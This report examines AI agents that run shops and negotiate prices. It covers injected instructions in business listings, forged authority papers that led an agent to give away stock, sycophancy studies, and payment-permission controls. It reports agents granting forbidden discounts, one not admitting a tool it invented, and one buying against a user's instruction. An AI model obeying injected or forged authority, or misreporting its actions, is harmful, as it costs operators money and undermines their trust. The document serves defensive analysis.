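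The researchers then had some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some businesses claimed false awards and certificates, some invented satisfied customers, and some warned that competitors were unsafe. Others inserted instructions telling the customer's agent which business to pick, and the stronger version of these instructions described a fake emergency.

These manipulations barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, although the stronger inserted instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Inserted instructions often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the manipulative business. False credentials and invented popularity also led GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send it extra payments. Qwen3-14B made few such payments, mainly because it seldom managed to pay anyone.

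Sonnet 4.5 also ran the second version of The Wall Street Journal's kiosk, though with fewer guardrails, and gave away the stock. The attacks were also very different. A restaurant's description is a fixed paragraph, so the attack ends once the agent dismisses it. At the kiosk, Claudius dismissed the forged board papers, but it and its supervising agent kept discussing them until the supervisor gave in.

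### Taking the first offer

Every model in the Microsoft experiment strongly preferred the first offer it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely choosing the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of the search results made little difference to the strongest models, so a business gained much more from replying quickly than from appearing at the top.

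Bansal, Hua and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would compete on speed instead of quality or price. The customers' loss depends on how much better the later offers are. In the researchers' test of search order, the businesses were identical, so taking the first offer cost customers nothing. But an agent that takes the first offer doesn't check whether the others are better, and a shop whose agent buys this way would pay too much whenever its cheapest wholesaler was slow to answer emails.

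### Employees' belongings and real money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, and no human could step in or approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or roughly $22 each. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

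Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time and didn't reveal until the end which one was real. In two of them, including the real one, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Since chance decided who got which model, differences between the models' results are unlikely to come from the people they represented.

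People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are 13% and 12% of the mean price, $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger models get better prices, but in their experiment the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. In Anthropic's market the two mattered about equally, possibly because Opus and Haiku are closer in ability than DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5.

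The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. On a 1-to-7 scale where 4 means fair to both sides, deals by Opus scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. An operator who reviews an agent's sales and finds them reasonable could miss a 13% loss in the same way. To detect it, the operator would need to know what another seller could have got for the same item.

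### Instructions to bargain hard

Some employees asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told them to start low and push. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions didn't significantly change how likely an item was to sell or how much a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was about $1 and no longer statistically significant.

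The instructions may still have helped. With only 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a dollar, which would be worth having when the median price was $12. But the result fits the behaviour of Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive that approved most requests for leniency, probably despite very fierce instructions. A higher asking price may help more than a tougher tone, because it gives the agent a specific number to hold to. But the people who asked for more may just have owned better things.

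Anthropic says it didn't make this market especially competitive or adversarial. The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and the company gave them the money. The experiment therefore offers good evidence about the disadvantage of having a weaker agent but very little about fraud.

### Sellers that stay just above cost

Several studies from 2026 give a seller a secret lowest price and then pressure the seller. In some of their published examples, the seller respects the limit but gives up most of its profit. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a buyer offered $19.00 for an item that cost the seller $18.75. The seller noted that the offer was above cost and accepted immediately, making 25 cents. It never contacted another buyer who had $40.11 to spend.

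*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer trained to open low and concede slowly. The buyer had a $56 budget and paid $30 for an item that had cost the seller $23.24. At one point the seller's private reasoning suggested that $25 was below $23.24, but the seller then corrected itself.

Researchers picked both conversations to show what training can do, so we can't tell from them how common such sales are. But the conversations show why a minimum price set at cost isn't enough to keep a shop in business. At 25 cents of profit per item, Andon Market would have to sell almost 1,000 items a day just to pay its rent.

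A seller can also weaken its position by revealing its lowest price, though this did little harm in one trial in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026). A seller running on GPT-5.2 truthfully volunteered that it could go no lower than $1.20 for two pounds of bananas, and it still got $1.55. The buyer was willing to pay up to $2.00, so an even split would have been $1.60. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. In one of its tests, an agent sells a Honda Civic with an asking price of $15,000 and a secret minimum of $12,000, and an adversarial buyer presses it over several messages. The agent fails if it even admits that a minimum exists.

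Buyers who want a profit have good reason to look for the seller's lowest price. The profit-seeking opponents in *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) asked for it directly, opened with very low offers and claimed to be in a hurry. They also cited cheaper offers elsewhere, much as some agents in Vending-Bench invented quotes to get better terms from suppliers.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining in a supply chain reached a deal 98% to 99% of the time, close to the 100% expected of perfectly rational traders. But they took about three rounds, where rational traders would have needed one or one and a half. After the study's deduction for delay, the agents kept only about two thirds of what they could have gained. The high agreement rate is no evidence that these agents would walk away from a bad deal, because a deal was always worth making in this study.

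### Which 2025 results still hold

The advantage of a stronger model is the finding that has been replicated most consistently. Project Deal found it with newer models than Zhu and colleagues used, and in E-Commerce Bench the choice of model affected prices much more than the type of supplier did.

The rates of selling below cost are less useful now because all nine models date from early 2025 or before. Newer small models still occasionally sell below cost, as in the simulated shop in Delhi. The 25-cent profit suggests that at least some sellers still accept poor offers too quickly.

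It's less clear whether agents still favour the first offer they receive. The newer models in E-Commerce Bench usually bargained a supplier down from its first quote, but that doesn't show whether they would wait to hear from a second supplier before accepting a deal.

### Thirty rounds and five weeks

Negotiations in Zhu and colleagues' experiment last at most 30 rounds, or about 60 messages. Katherine Long of The Wall Street Journal exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius before it announced that everything would be free. Under a 30-round limit, that conversation would have ended less than halfway through, and Claudius would have appeared to hold firm on price.

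Each sale in that experiment also starts with no record of earlier sales, so the seller loses money from a discount only on that sale. Customers in Anthropic's office could cite a colleague's discount or an invented earlier promise, which works only on a seller that has made earlier sales. The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal had some continuity between sales because they shared a market, but none of them ran a shop with regular customers.

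The experiments also mostly measure the price at the moment of sale, so they would have recorded the fall in discounts under Seymour Cash but not the rise in refunds.

Longer contact might also help a seller learn which buyers always pay full price and which only pretend to be about to leave. The Microsoft market couldn't test this because its agents didn't learn from earlier sales. Most buyers in E-Commerce Bench showed no clear sign of learning from earlier sales either.

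Short tests are therefore more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. A model that is given a car's cost and still sells the car at a loss within 30 rounds is unlikely to do better with customers who can come back every day. To test a model that avoids such losses, researchers could let the same buyers return to it for a month, with a record of what everyone had paid, and compare its prices and refunds in the first and last weeks.

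## Why persuasion works: what the cases have in common

The newsroom was the only one of the seven cases in which customers talked the agent into most of its losses. In Anthropic's offices, persuasion by customers was one cause among several. In the other cases, most of the losses came from bad buying, bad pricing, rent or dishonest suppliers.

| Case | Money at risk | Who could talk to the agent | What it controlled | Main cause of loss | What stopped the loss |
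|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first office shop | $1,000 | Employees | Stock, prices, discounts | Metal cubes sold below cost, plus discounts and gifts | Nothing during the five weeks |
| The same shop, second phase | Not published | Employees and an AI chief executive | Prices, discounts, refunds | Refunds, credits and some unprofitable products | Price checks, newer models and fewer attempts, in unknown proportions |
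| The Wall Street Journal's kiosk | $1,000 | Nearly 70 journalists | Prices, and orders up to $80 in the second version | A false rule and forged papers that made everything free | The end of the trial, and the return of the console |
| Store and café | $100,000 for the store, at least $21,000 for the café | Shoppers, staff, suppliers, officials | Stock, prices, staffing | Sales too low to cover rent and wages, and poor ordering | Nothing so far |
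| Vending-Bench | $500, simulated | Simulated suppliers, customers and rivals | Stock, prices, refunds | Fraud, high purchase prices or empty machines, depending on the model | No outside control, though some models checked suppliers better |
| Shops compared with fixed rules | Up to $80,000, simulated | Hagglers and suppliers, in some of the simulations | Buying and pricing | Too much or too little stock, and prices below full cost | Simple rules, when a program ran the shop |
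| Bargaining experiments | Usually one sale at a time, mostly simulated | The other side's agent | The price of that sale | Compromises beyond the agent's own limit | Knowing the cost, for the stronger models |

There are five plausible explanations for why agents give in. Anthropic and Andon Labs proposed three of them: training to be helpful, a full context window, and a supervisor too similar to the agent it supervised. All three began as guesses, and only the first has much independent research behind it. The best-supported explanation is that the agents usually had no way of checking who was writing to them or whether that person had any authority.

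### Training that rewards agreement

After the second phase of its office shop, Anthropic suspected that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful. Other researchers have since measured this kind of sycophancy directly. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that this training increases agreement whenever the ratings favour agreeing with users over correcting them.

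*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this tendency. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. When users asserted something false, models reversed 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgments.

To see when models give in, Yang and colleagues asked eight models 200 questions, then pushed a wrong answer or a one-sided opinion three times in a row. The models adopted it in 1.3% of conversations about established facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where refuting it meant combining many clues. They gave in 77% of the time when users wanted approval for a personal choice, but only 13.1% of the time on contested policies, where developers train models to stay neutral.

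So a model resists best when it can easily check the claim, or when its training has given it a rule against agreeing. When customers asked for discounts in Anthropic's first shop, the agent often couldn't see what the item had cost, and no rule forbade discounts. Selling methamphetamine does break a rule, which may be why the same agent refused to do it. The comparison with the experiment is inexact because its users were making choices about their own lives, while a discount costs the operator money, and because its models had no system prompt telling them to make a profit.

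Most concessions on the hard puzzles came from models that couldn't solve them. Models gave in 35.5% of the time on puzzles they nearly always got wrong, and 3.5% of the time on puzzles they usually got right. When Yang and colleagues set two of the models to maximum reasoning, neither gave in on any puzzle or equation. An agent that can't see purchase costs is in much the same position as a model with a puzzle it can't solve, and the customer may be the only one who sounds sure of the right price. Showing the agent its costs may therefore protect it against some persuasion as well as against mistakes it would make on its own.

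To separate sycophancy from poor business skill, a researcher has to change the pressure and keep the facts the same. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets two conditions for a model that isn't sycophantic. Its answers must change when the evidence changes, and they must not change when a user only adds pressure:

probability of an answer, given pressure and evidence = probability of that answer, given the same evidence alone

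A researcher could show a shop agent the stock record and ask for a price on the $15 item, once plainly and once with a plea about a hard week. An agent that offers $9 both times is bad at pricing, but if it offers $15 to the plain request and $9 after the plea, the plea lowered the price.

Nobody seems to have published this test on a real shop, but one model's results suggest that the two weaknesses are separate. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) found in *Correction or Manipulation?* that GPT-6 Luna (unrelated to the shop agent Luna) was one of the two best of seven models at telling users who were right from users who were wrong. But it came last of 16 models in the wholesale-buying simulation by Bansal and colleagues, where nobody pleads with the buyer, losing an average of $8,667 a quarter.

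Basta and colleagues also explain why a low rate of giving in isn't enough. They pushed each model towards wrong answers on questions it had got right, and towards right answers on questions it had got wrong. From these two rates they calculated a score called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(share of right users it gives in to) − *z*(share of wrong users it gives in to)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A refund desk that pays 80% of valid claims and 20% of false ones scores about 1.7. One that pays 95% of valid claims and 80% of false ones scores about 0.8. A desk that pays the same share of valid and false claims scores 0, however strict it is.

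Under pressure, the two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 gave in to nearly all users, whether they were right or wrong. Instructing it to change its answer only on evidence that held up made it much firmer with both. When users claimed authority, its concession rate fell from 97% to 11% for users who were wrong and from 99% to 38% for users who were right. A shop agent that changed in this way would refuse many valid refunds.

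There is good evidence that models tend to agree with people, and fairly good evidence that training contributes to this. Anthropic conjectures that this tendency caused the shops' losses, but that hasn't been confirmed. The tendency also can't hold in every situation, since Claude Opus 5 left customers' refund emails unanswered in a simulation where it was told to make as much money as possible.

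### No way to check who is asking

The agents in these cases judged who had authority largely by what the messages said. The impostor who nearly bought MacBooks for $5 fooled the agent because it saw only the name on his Slack profile. Andon Labs also reports that one of its agents created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

Developers try to solve part of this problem in training. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI described an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the operator's system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text from web pages and tools. They trained a model on generated examples to follow compatible messages but, when two conflicted, to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranking one. The model became better at resisting attacks, including some kinds it hadn't been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests.

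Current models can very reliably put a clear operator rule above a customer's claims. In their second study, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models handle customer support for an invented company. The policy allowed a change of email address only when a system message confirmed the customer had passed verification. Simulated customers claimed authority, said others agreed with them, cited sources or just repeated the request. Five models never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each, and they still carried out at least 98% of the verified requests.

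One of those five was Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer in the first study, so an agreeable model can apparently still follow a strict policy. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, did worse, making unauthorised changes in 36% of the conversations where an unverified customer claimed authority, but in no more than 5% under any other kind of pressure.

Unlike the shop agents, these support agents had a statement about the customer that the customer couldn't write. Telling an agent whose instructions come first doesn't replace that statement. The published part of Anthropic's first shop prompt has no rule on discounts, so a customer who asked for one wasn't contradicting anything in it. Katherine Long used forged papers to claim that the people in charge had made a decision. An agent that always puts its operator first would still have to work out whether that was true.

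Andon Labs' shop agents didn't always follow clear rules, either, and gave discounts that their instructions explicitly forbade. They ran on models from 2025 and worked for months among customers who kept asking for discounts, whereas each support conversation lasted only a few turns. It is hard to know which of these differences matters most.

Documents seem to be especially persuasive. In the first study by Basta and colleagues, some users cited a textbook the model couldn't consult. Five of the seven models gave in more readily to them than to users who simply disagreed, and four became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The textbooks cited for wrong answers didn't exist. More forceful wording made little difference, so shop agents may be more vulnerable to forged documents than to angry customers.

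### Long conversations

In short tests, AI models gave in most often after the first push. Of the concessions that lasted to the end of Yang and colleagues' conversations, 84% first appeared after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. Basta and colleagues found that the first push was the most dangerous in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and set of questions. In the support study, customers who only repeated their request never obtained an unauthorised change in 1,260 conversations. Anthropic and Andon Labs told The Wall Street Journal that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window filled up. If long conversations weaken earlier instructions, an agent should become more likely to give in as a conversation goes on, which is the opposite of what happened in these short tests.

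But these tests stop after a few pushes, while Long exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius. She also built up a story that gave Claudius a role, rather than pressing the same point repeatedly as the simulated users did.

Yang and colleagues mention earlier research in which models that took a wrong turn early in a conversation rarely recovered. One likely reason is that each reply becomes part of the text the model reads next. By the time Claudius announced that everything would be free, its context window probably held dozens of its own messages that went along with the Soviet story. Andon Labs saw something similar among its agents, whose language grew more grandiose as they wrote to each other. In this account, the agent still has its instructions, but its own earlier messages now weigh against them.

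A tester could tell the two explanations apart by filling the agent's context window with 140 ordinary messages about crisps, then asking it to make everything free. If the agent agreed, length alone could weaken the instructions. If it agreed only after 140 messages about Moscow, the content of the conversation would matter more.

Neither Vending-Bench nor the wholesale-buying simulation gives much support to the memory explanation, so the developers' idea that a full context window caused the newsroom's losses remains a conjecture.

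### Trying again

An agent that refuses almost every time can still lose money if customers keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of the 70 or so journalists in the newsroom's channel had tried twice, that would have been 140 attempts. If an agent gives in to 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of the 140 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^140, or about 76%. To keep that chance below 5%, the agent could give in no more than about once in 2,700 attempts.

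Even very good test results don't establish that a model will always follow its policy. A model that broke the support policy in 0.3% of conversations would still have about a 6% chance of completing 960 conversations without a failure. Over 140 conversations, it would have about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. Suppose 1% of all possible stories always work on an agent and the rest never do. If 140 customers each try a different story, picked at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 76%. But if one customer picks a story at random and tells it 140 times, the chance is only 1%.

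Yang and colleagues' results look more like the case of that stubborn customer. About 11% of their conversations ended in a concession that began with the first push. If each of the three pushes had an independent 11% chance of success, about 30% of the conversations would have ended in a concession, but only 13.2% did. The formula therefore overstates what one person can achieve by repetition.

It can also understate what a group of customers can achieve, because customers learn from refusals and change their approach. In tests on models that handle images as well as text, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that claims of authority worked better than social pressure at first, but that social pressure worked better when users kept pushing. Customers also learn from one another, as they did in Anthropic's office and in the newsroom.

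Customers can keep trying after the agent refuses, and a single successful attempt can lead it to set every price to zero. Three attempts a day is plausible for Andon Labs' office sites, and at that rate a machine would face 140 attempts in under seven weeks.

The formula is sound, but nobody has published *p* for a real shop, so the 76% is an illustration, not an estimate. The formula also doesn't describe Long's conversation well. The 140 messages probably include Claudius's replies, so she would have sent about 70, and each of hers built on the last.

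### A supervisor on the same model

Anthropic attributed the weaknesses of Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, partly to its running on the same underlying model as Claudius. This explanation combines two ideas, that copies of a model make the same mistakes and that a supervisor learns of each request from an agent the customer has already persuaded.

A model isn't always lenient with models from the same developer. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the replies in their experiment, which included replies by other models from the same two developers. In 30 disputed cases that involved a model from one grader's own developer, that grader was the stricter one 24 times. But the graders had an easier job than Seymour Cash, because they saw the conversation itself, worked from fixed marking rules, and had nobody arguing with them.

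The simulated shop in Delhi is a better test of second-hand information, because its manager relies on reports from staff played by the same model as the manager. Churiwal and colleagues checked the cashier's reported sales against the till. Two of the four models reported them correctly every day. gpt-oss-20b got them wrong on 6% of days, by as much as Rs 16,854, and LFM2.5 got them wrong on 27%.

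The same model can also catch its own mistakes. When gpt-oss-20b's helper reported a Rs 10,000 payment that had never happened, the bookkeeper contradicted it that night, presumably because it could check the cash book. Access to the shop's records might have helped Seymour Cash too.

Neither idea fully explains the newsroom case, where both agents distrusted the forged board papers until they had discussed them at length. Andon Labs found that its agents' messages to each other were consistently wordier and less professional than their messages to customers, so adding a supervisor also adds a conversation that can go wrong.

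The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few incidents. Anthropic could test it by sending the same requests for leniency to two supervisors, one running on the shop agent's model and one on a different model, each with and without direct access to the shop's records.

### Human staff and false authority

People fall for false authority too, so replacing the agent with a person wouldn't make a shop safe from a well-made forgery. Fraudsters email accounts departments posing as the chief executive or a regular supplier. In 2024, the FBI received reports of about $2.8 billion in losses from business email fraud.

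Human staff have some protections that Claudius lacked. A clerk remembers customers without looking them up, so she would probably know whether she had promised one of them $200. She can also privately ask a colleague, who may see the request differently. Her other work and the end of her shift limit how long anyone can spend trying to persuade her, whereas Claudius spent hours discussing whether it was a Soviet vending machine.

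A clerk who gives away stock may lose her job and the income she lives on. The prompt for Anthropic's first agent mentioned going bankrupt, but the agent didn't need the shop's money to live. When Axel Backlund of Andon Labs challenged an agent about a shopping tool it had invented, he warned that the company might replace its model or shut it down. The agent offered to stop using the tool but didn't admit that the tool didn't exist.

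Yang and colleagues compare their results with research on human conformity. People follow others when they are unsure, as the models did on hard puzzles. They also do so to be accepted, which resembles the models' approval of personal choices. But people don't seem to predict well what will sway a model. Basta and colleagues had four people rate how much pressure each of their messages put on the reader, and the four agreed closely. Messages rated as more forceful made only one of the seven models clearly more likely to give in, and they made both GPT-6 models less likely to.

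No published study appears to directly compare how human staff and AI agents respond to the same attempts at persuasion. Backlund and Petersson had one person play the original Vending-Bench, but nobody in that simulation was trying to cheat the player. The design of *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) comes closer. Each participant gets an imaginary $100 and is told not to give it away easily, and an AI has up to ten rounds to try to get it. Researchers could give a model the same $100 and instructions, then compare how much people and models hand over.

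That would still be a short game with no real money. To run the test in a real shop, Andon Labs could pay a clerk to answer the newsroom's Slack messages for three weeks under the name Claudius, with the same $1,000 and the same control over prices. Part of the clerk's pay would have to depend on the profit, because otherwise she might go along with the free-for-all for fun, as the journalists did.

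## What limits autonomy in practice: approvals, hard limits and liability

An operator can't currently make a shop's agent impossible to persuade, but can limit how much money the agent can lose when someone persuades it. A shop can lose money through orders, prices, refunds, wages and promises about the future, and each of these needs its own limit.

### What each control stops and costs

Human approval can stop almost any loss, provided that the person approving has the facts and, unlike the columnist at The Wall Street Journal, wants to prevent it. The cost is that person's time. Suppose a check takes three minutes of an employee's time at $20 an hour, so it costs $1. If 5% of the agent's decisions are bad and the employee catches 80% of those, a check pays for itself when

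loss from a bad decision > cost of the check / (share that are bad × share caught) = $1 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $25

An $80 order for something unsellable exceeds that threshold, but a $3.75 discount does not. The least certain number here is the share of bad orders that the reviewer catches. An employee who has approved fifty sensible orders in a row may barely read the next one, and if she catches only 20% of the bad ones, the threshold rises to $100.

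A cap on the size of an order prevents a single ruinous purchase, but an agent can get around it by placing several smaller orders, so the day's total needs a cap too. Small orders also cost more to deliver. Mona placed ten orders in two days and wasted $106 on delivery fees, nearly $11 an order. A fee like that adds about 13% to an $80 order, which is more than many grocers earn on the goods.

A price floor in the checkout software blocks giveaways and oversized discounts, whatever story the customer told, but it also blocks some good decisions. Suppose a café has 20 sandwiches that cost it $4 each and expire tonight, and customers will buy them all at $2 but none at $4. The café has already spent the $80, so selling at $2 would bring in $40, while a floor set at cost would bring in nothing. The tungsten cubes in Anthropic's office may have been a similar case. If employees would never have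 paid what the cubes cost, a floor would have left the shop with 40 unsold cubes, and it could have prevented the loss only by not ordering them.

The operator can lower the price floor as the expiry date approaches, or allow the agent a small weekly budget for sales below cost. Either way, the agent mustn't be able to edit the recorded costs and dates. Otherwise a customer could get crisps below cost by persuading the agent to record that they expire tonight.

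Refunds need a cap because an agent under pressure to stop giving discounts may give refunds instead, as seems to have happened under Seymour Cash. The cap should also count store credit, at face value, on the day the agent issues it. If a faulty machine takes $80 from customers in a day, a $50 cap holds up $30 of valid refunds, so the software should pass those claims to a person instead of rejecting them. A cap doesn't help when an agent refunds too little, as Claude Opus 5 did in Vending-Bench. For that, TechRepublic recommends human review of refund denials above a set value.

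Requiring customers to pay before the agent places a special order shifts the risk of an unwanted item from the shop to them, and some will shop elsewhere. The agent can still charge too little, but software could hold each order until the customer's payment exceeds the supplier's quote, including delivery.

Confirmation through a separate channel is the useful control against invented rules and forged papers. Before the agent acts on a claim of authority, the software sends a question to a phone number that the operator registered when the shop opened. The list of people to ask has to exist before anyone makes such a claim, and Seymour Cash probably had no list beforehand. Confirmation takes time, so the shop should keep charging normal prices while it waits. A customer who only pleads won't trigger the check, because they aren't claiming any authority.

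The operator also needs a record that the agent can't rewrite. In *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, the lawyers Wagner and Mushahwar imagine an agent whose instructions somebody altered before a payment went out, and ask who could show what the company had approved. They suggest that companies redesign controls that assume a human is clicking "approve".

Hiring and contracts need human review because a spending cap can miss them. Signing the onion contract would have cost Anthropic's shop nothing that day, so an $80 limit would have allowed it, even though the possible loss was unlimited. Review by a person who knows some law is slower and more expensive than a software check, but a small shop signs few contracts. Andon Labs employs Luna's staff itself and says, according to Observer, that "no one's livelihood depends on an A.I.'s judgment alone."

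### Adding up the exposure

Imagine a shop with $600 of stock, valued at what the shop paid for it. The agent can place five orders a day of up to $80 each, pay out up to $50 a day in refunds and credits, and set any price it likes. At worst, it spends $400 on things nobody wants, gives away the stock and refunds people who bought nothing:

exposure in one day = 5 × $80 + $600 + $50 = $1,050

A price floor at cost removes the $600 and leaves $450. But the floor only works this well because refunds have a cap. Without that cap, the agent could sell the whole stock at cost and then refund every sale.

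| Limits besides the order cap | Worst loss in one day | Worst loss in seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Refund cap | $1,050 | $3,750 |
| Price floor | At least $1,000 | At least $3,400 |
| Refund cap and price floor | $450 | $3,150 |
| Both, and human approval for every order after the first each day | $130 | $910 |

With either limit alone, the shop could still lose about $1,000 on the first day. Using both cuts that possible loss by more than half.

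The weekly column assumes that nobody checks the accounts for seven days. The agent can give away the original stock only once, but it can waste $400 on orders every day. The floor therefore removes 57% of the exposure for an operator who checks the accounts daily, but only 16% for one who checks weekly.

A prepaid account that cannot go below zero, which the Journal's kiosk evidently lacked, would limit total spending on orders and cash refunds. It wouldn't protect the stock or stop the agent from signing a contract.

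These figures are worst cases, and losses on most days would be far smaller. The operator can still use them to judge whether the business would survive such a loss.

### How payment systems record permission

Payment companies are building similar limits into cards and bank transfers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one of the more detailed public designs. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* centers on the *mandate*, a record of what an agent may do, digitally signed so that others can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. One mandate covers what the agent buys, and a linked one covers the payment.

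For a shop that lets its agent order drinks while the owner is away, the process would look like this:

1. The agent drafts limits, such as $80 today, at one wholesaler, for soft drinks.
2. The owner reads the limits on a screen that ordinary program code controls, with no language model involved, and signs them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the wholesaler signs its contents and price.
4. The agent signs a final mandate for that exact basket.
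5. The wholesaler and the payment companies compare the final mandate with the owner's limits, again in ordinary code.

If the basket comes to $95, the check fails, even if the agent has heard a good reason to spend more. If the owner is present, they see the finished basket and sign for it themselves.

AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing the owner's limits for a second basket unless the first one failed. But AP2 gives this instruction to the shopping agent, which it treats as a potential attacker, so a careful operator would want the payment company to enforce it as well.

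OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol as a common language for agents and businesses. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, part of the protocol, the seller's payment company issues a token that replaces the card number. The token works once, for one seller and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The seller remains responsible for refunds and disputed charges.

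OpenAI shelved its first in-chat checkout in early 2026. It tried again on 13 November with a wallet for its agents, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Each approval leaves a record of what the user authorised. For now, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use the wallet.

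Visa's June agreement with OpenAI was meant to allow more delegation. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants the agent could use and decide which purchases need approval. Visa says it enforces these settings itself, which would make them hard limits. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, Visa also ties each payment token to one agent, so a different agent shouldn't be able to spend with it.

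Mastercard has announced a scheme for agents that buy services for a business. In Fortune's (2026) example, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy web services and advertising for a launch.

These companies don't yet share a finished standard. In April 2026, Google handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes secure-login standards, and Mastercard contributed its own framework for recording what a user approved. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop both contributions.

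### What a valid permission leaves out

None of these systems checks whether a purchase is wise. Anyone who adds a new kind of limit to AP2 has to supply a procedure a computer can follow to test it, which is easier for "no more than $80" than for "only things that will sell". Mona's 120 eggs could have passed every check, since eggs are food, a wholesaler sells them and they don't cost much. To block the purchase, a system would have needed the information that the café had no stove.

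Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, makes the same point in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026): "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." In her example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The agent has permission for every payment, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered.

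An agent can also use an old permission to do something the user has since forbidden. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access to the shop that the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer sees valid access and completes the sale, because the agent's provider never passed on the instruction not to buy. AP2's limits would help here if the user had signed them for this one task, but a general permission to shop would not.

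The larger gap for a shop operator is that these schemes control only what an agent buys. The Journal's kiosk lost its stock because its prices were zero, so there was no payment for a card company to refuse. In the exposure example, even a perfect payment system would limit only the $400 of orders, so the operator would still need the price floor and the refund cap.

### When the agent pays for the wrong thing

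American payment law mostly leaves such losses with the person or business that let the agent pay. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a lawyers' briefing, explains how this depends on the kind of account.

If a consumer gives an agent their bank account or debit card details, the law presumes that the consumer authorised the transfers the agent makes, even ones the consumer never intended. Credit card rules also treat a payment as authorised if whoever made it appears to have authority. But a cardholder can dispute goods that arrive different from what was agreed, and in practice the seller then bears the loss.

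A shop's bank transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules that every US state has adopted. The bank and the shop can agree on a reasonable security procedure, and if the bank follows it in good faith, the shop generally has to honour the payment even if nobody authorised it. So if an agent pays a fraudulent wholesaler by bank transfer, its operator can't expect much help from the bank.

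It is much less clear whether the operator can recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That would give providers a good reason to make their agents more reliable, but it wouldn't help much when the instructions are as vague as "make a profit".

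Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For a shop, the answer would depend on the loss. The provider is better placed to stop its model from inventing a payment account, as Claudius did. The operator can add a price floor for less than it would cost anyone to train a model never to give in. Working out who was responsible for each bad $80 order would cost more than the order, so the two companies would do better to settle liability in their contract.

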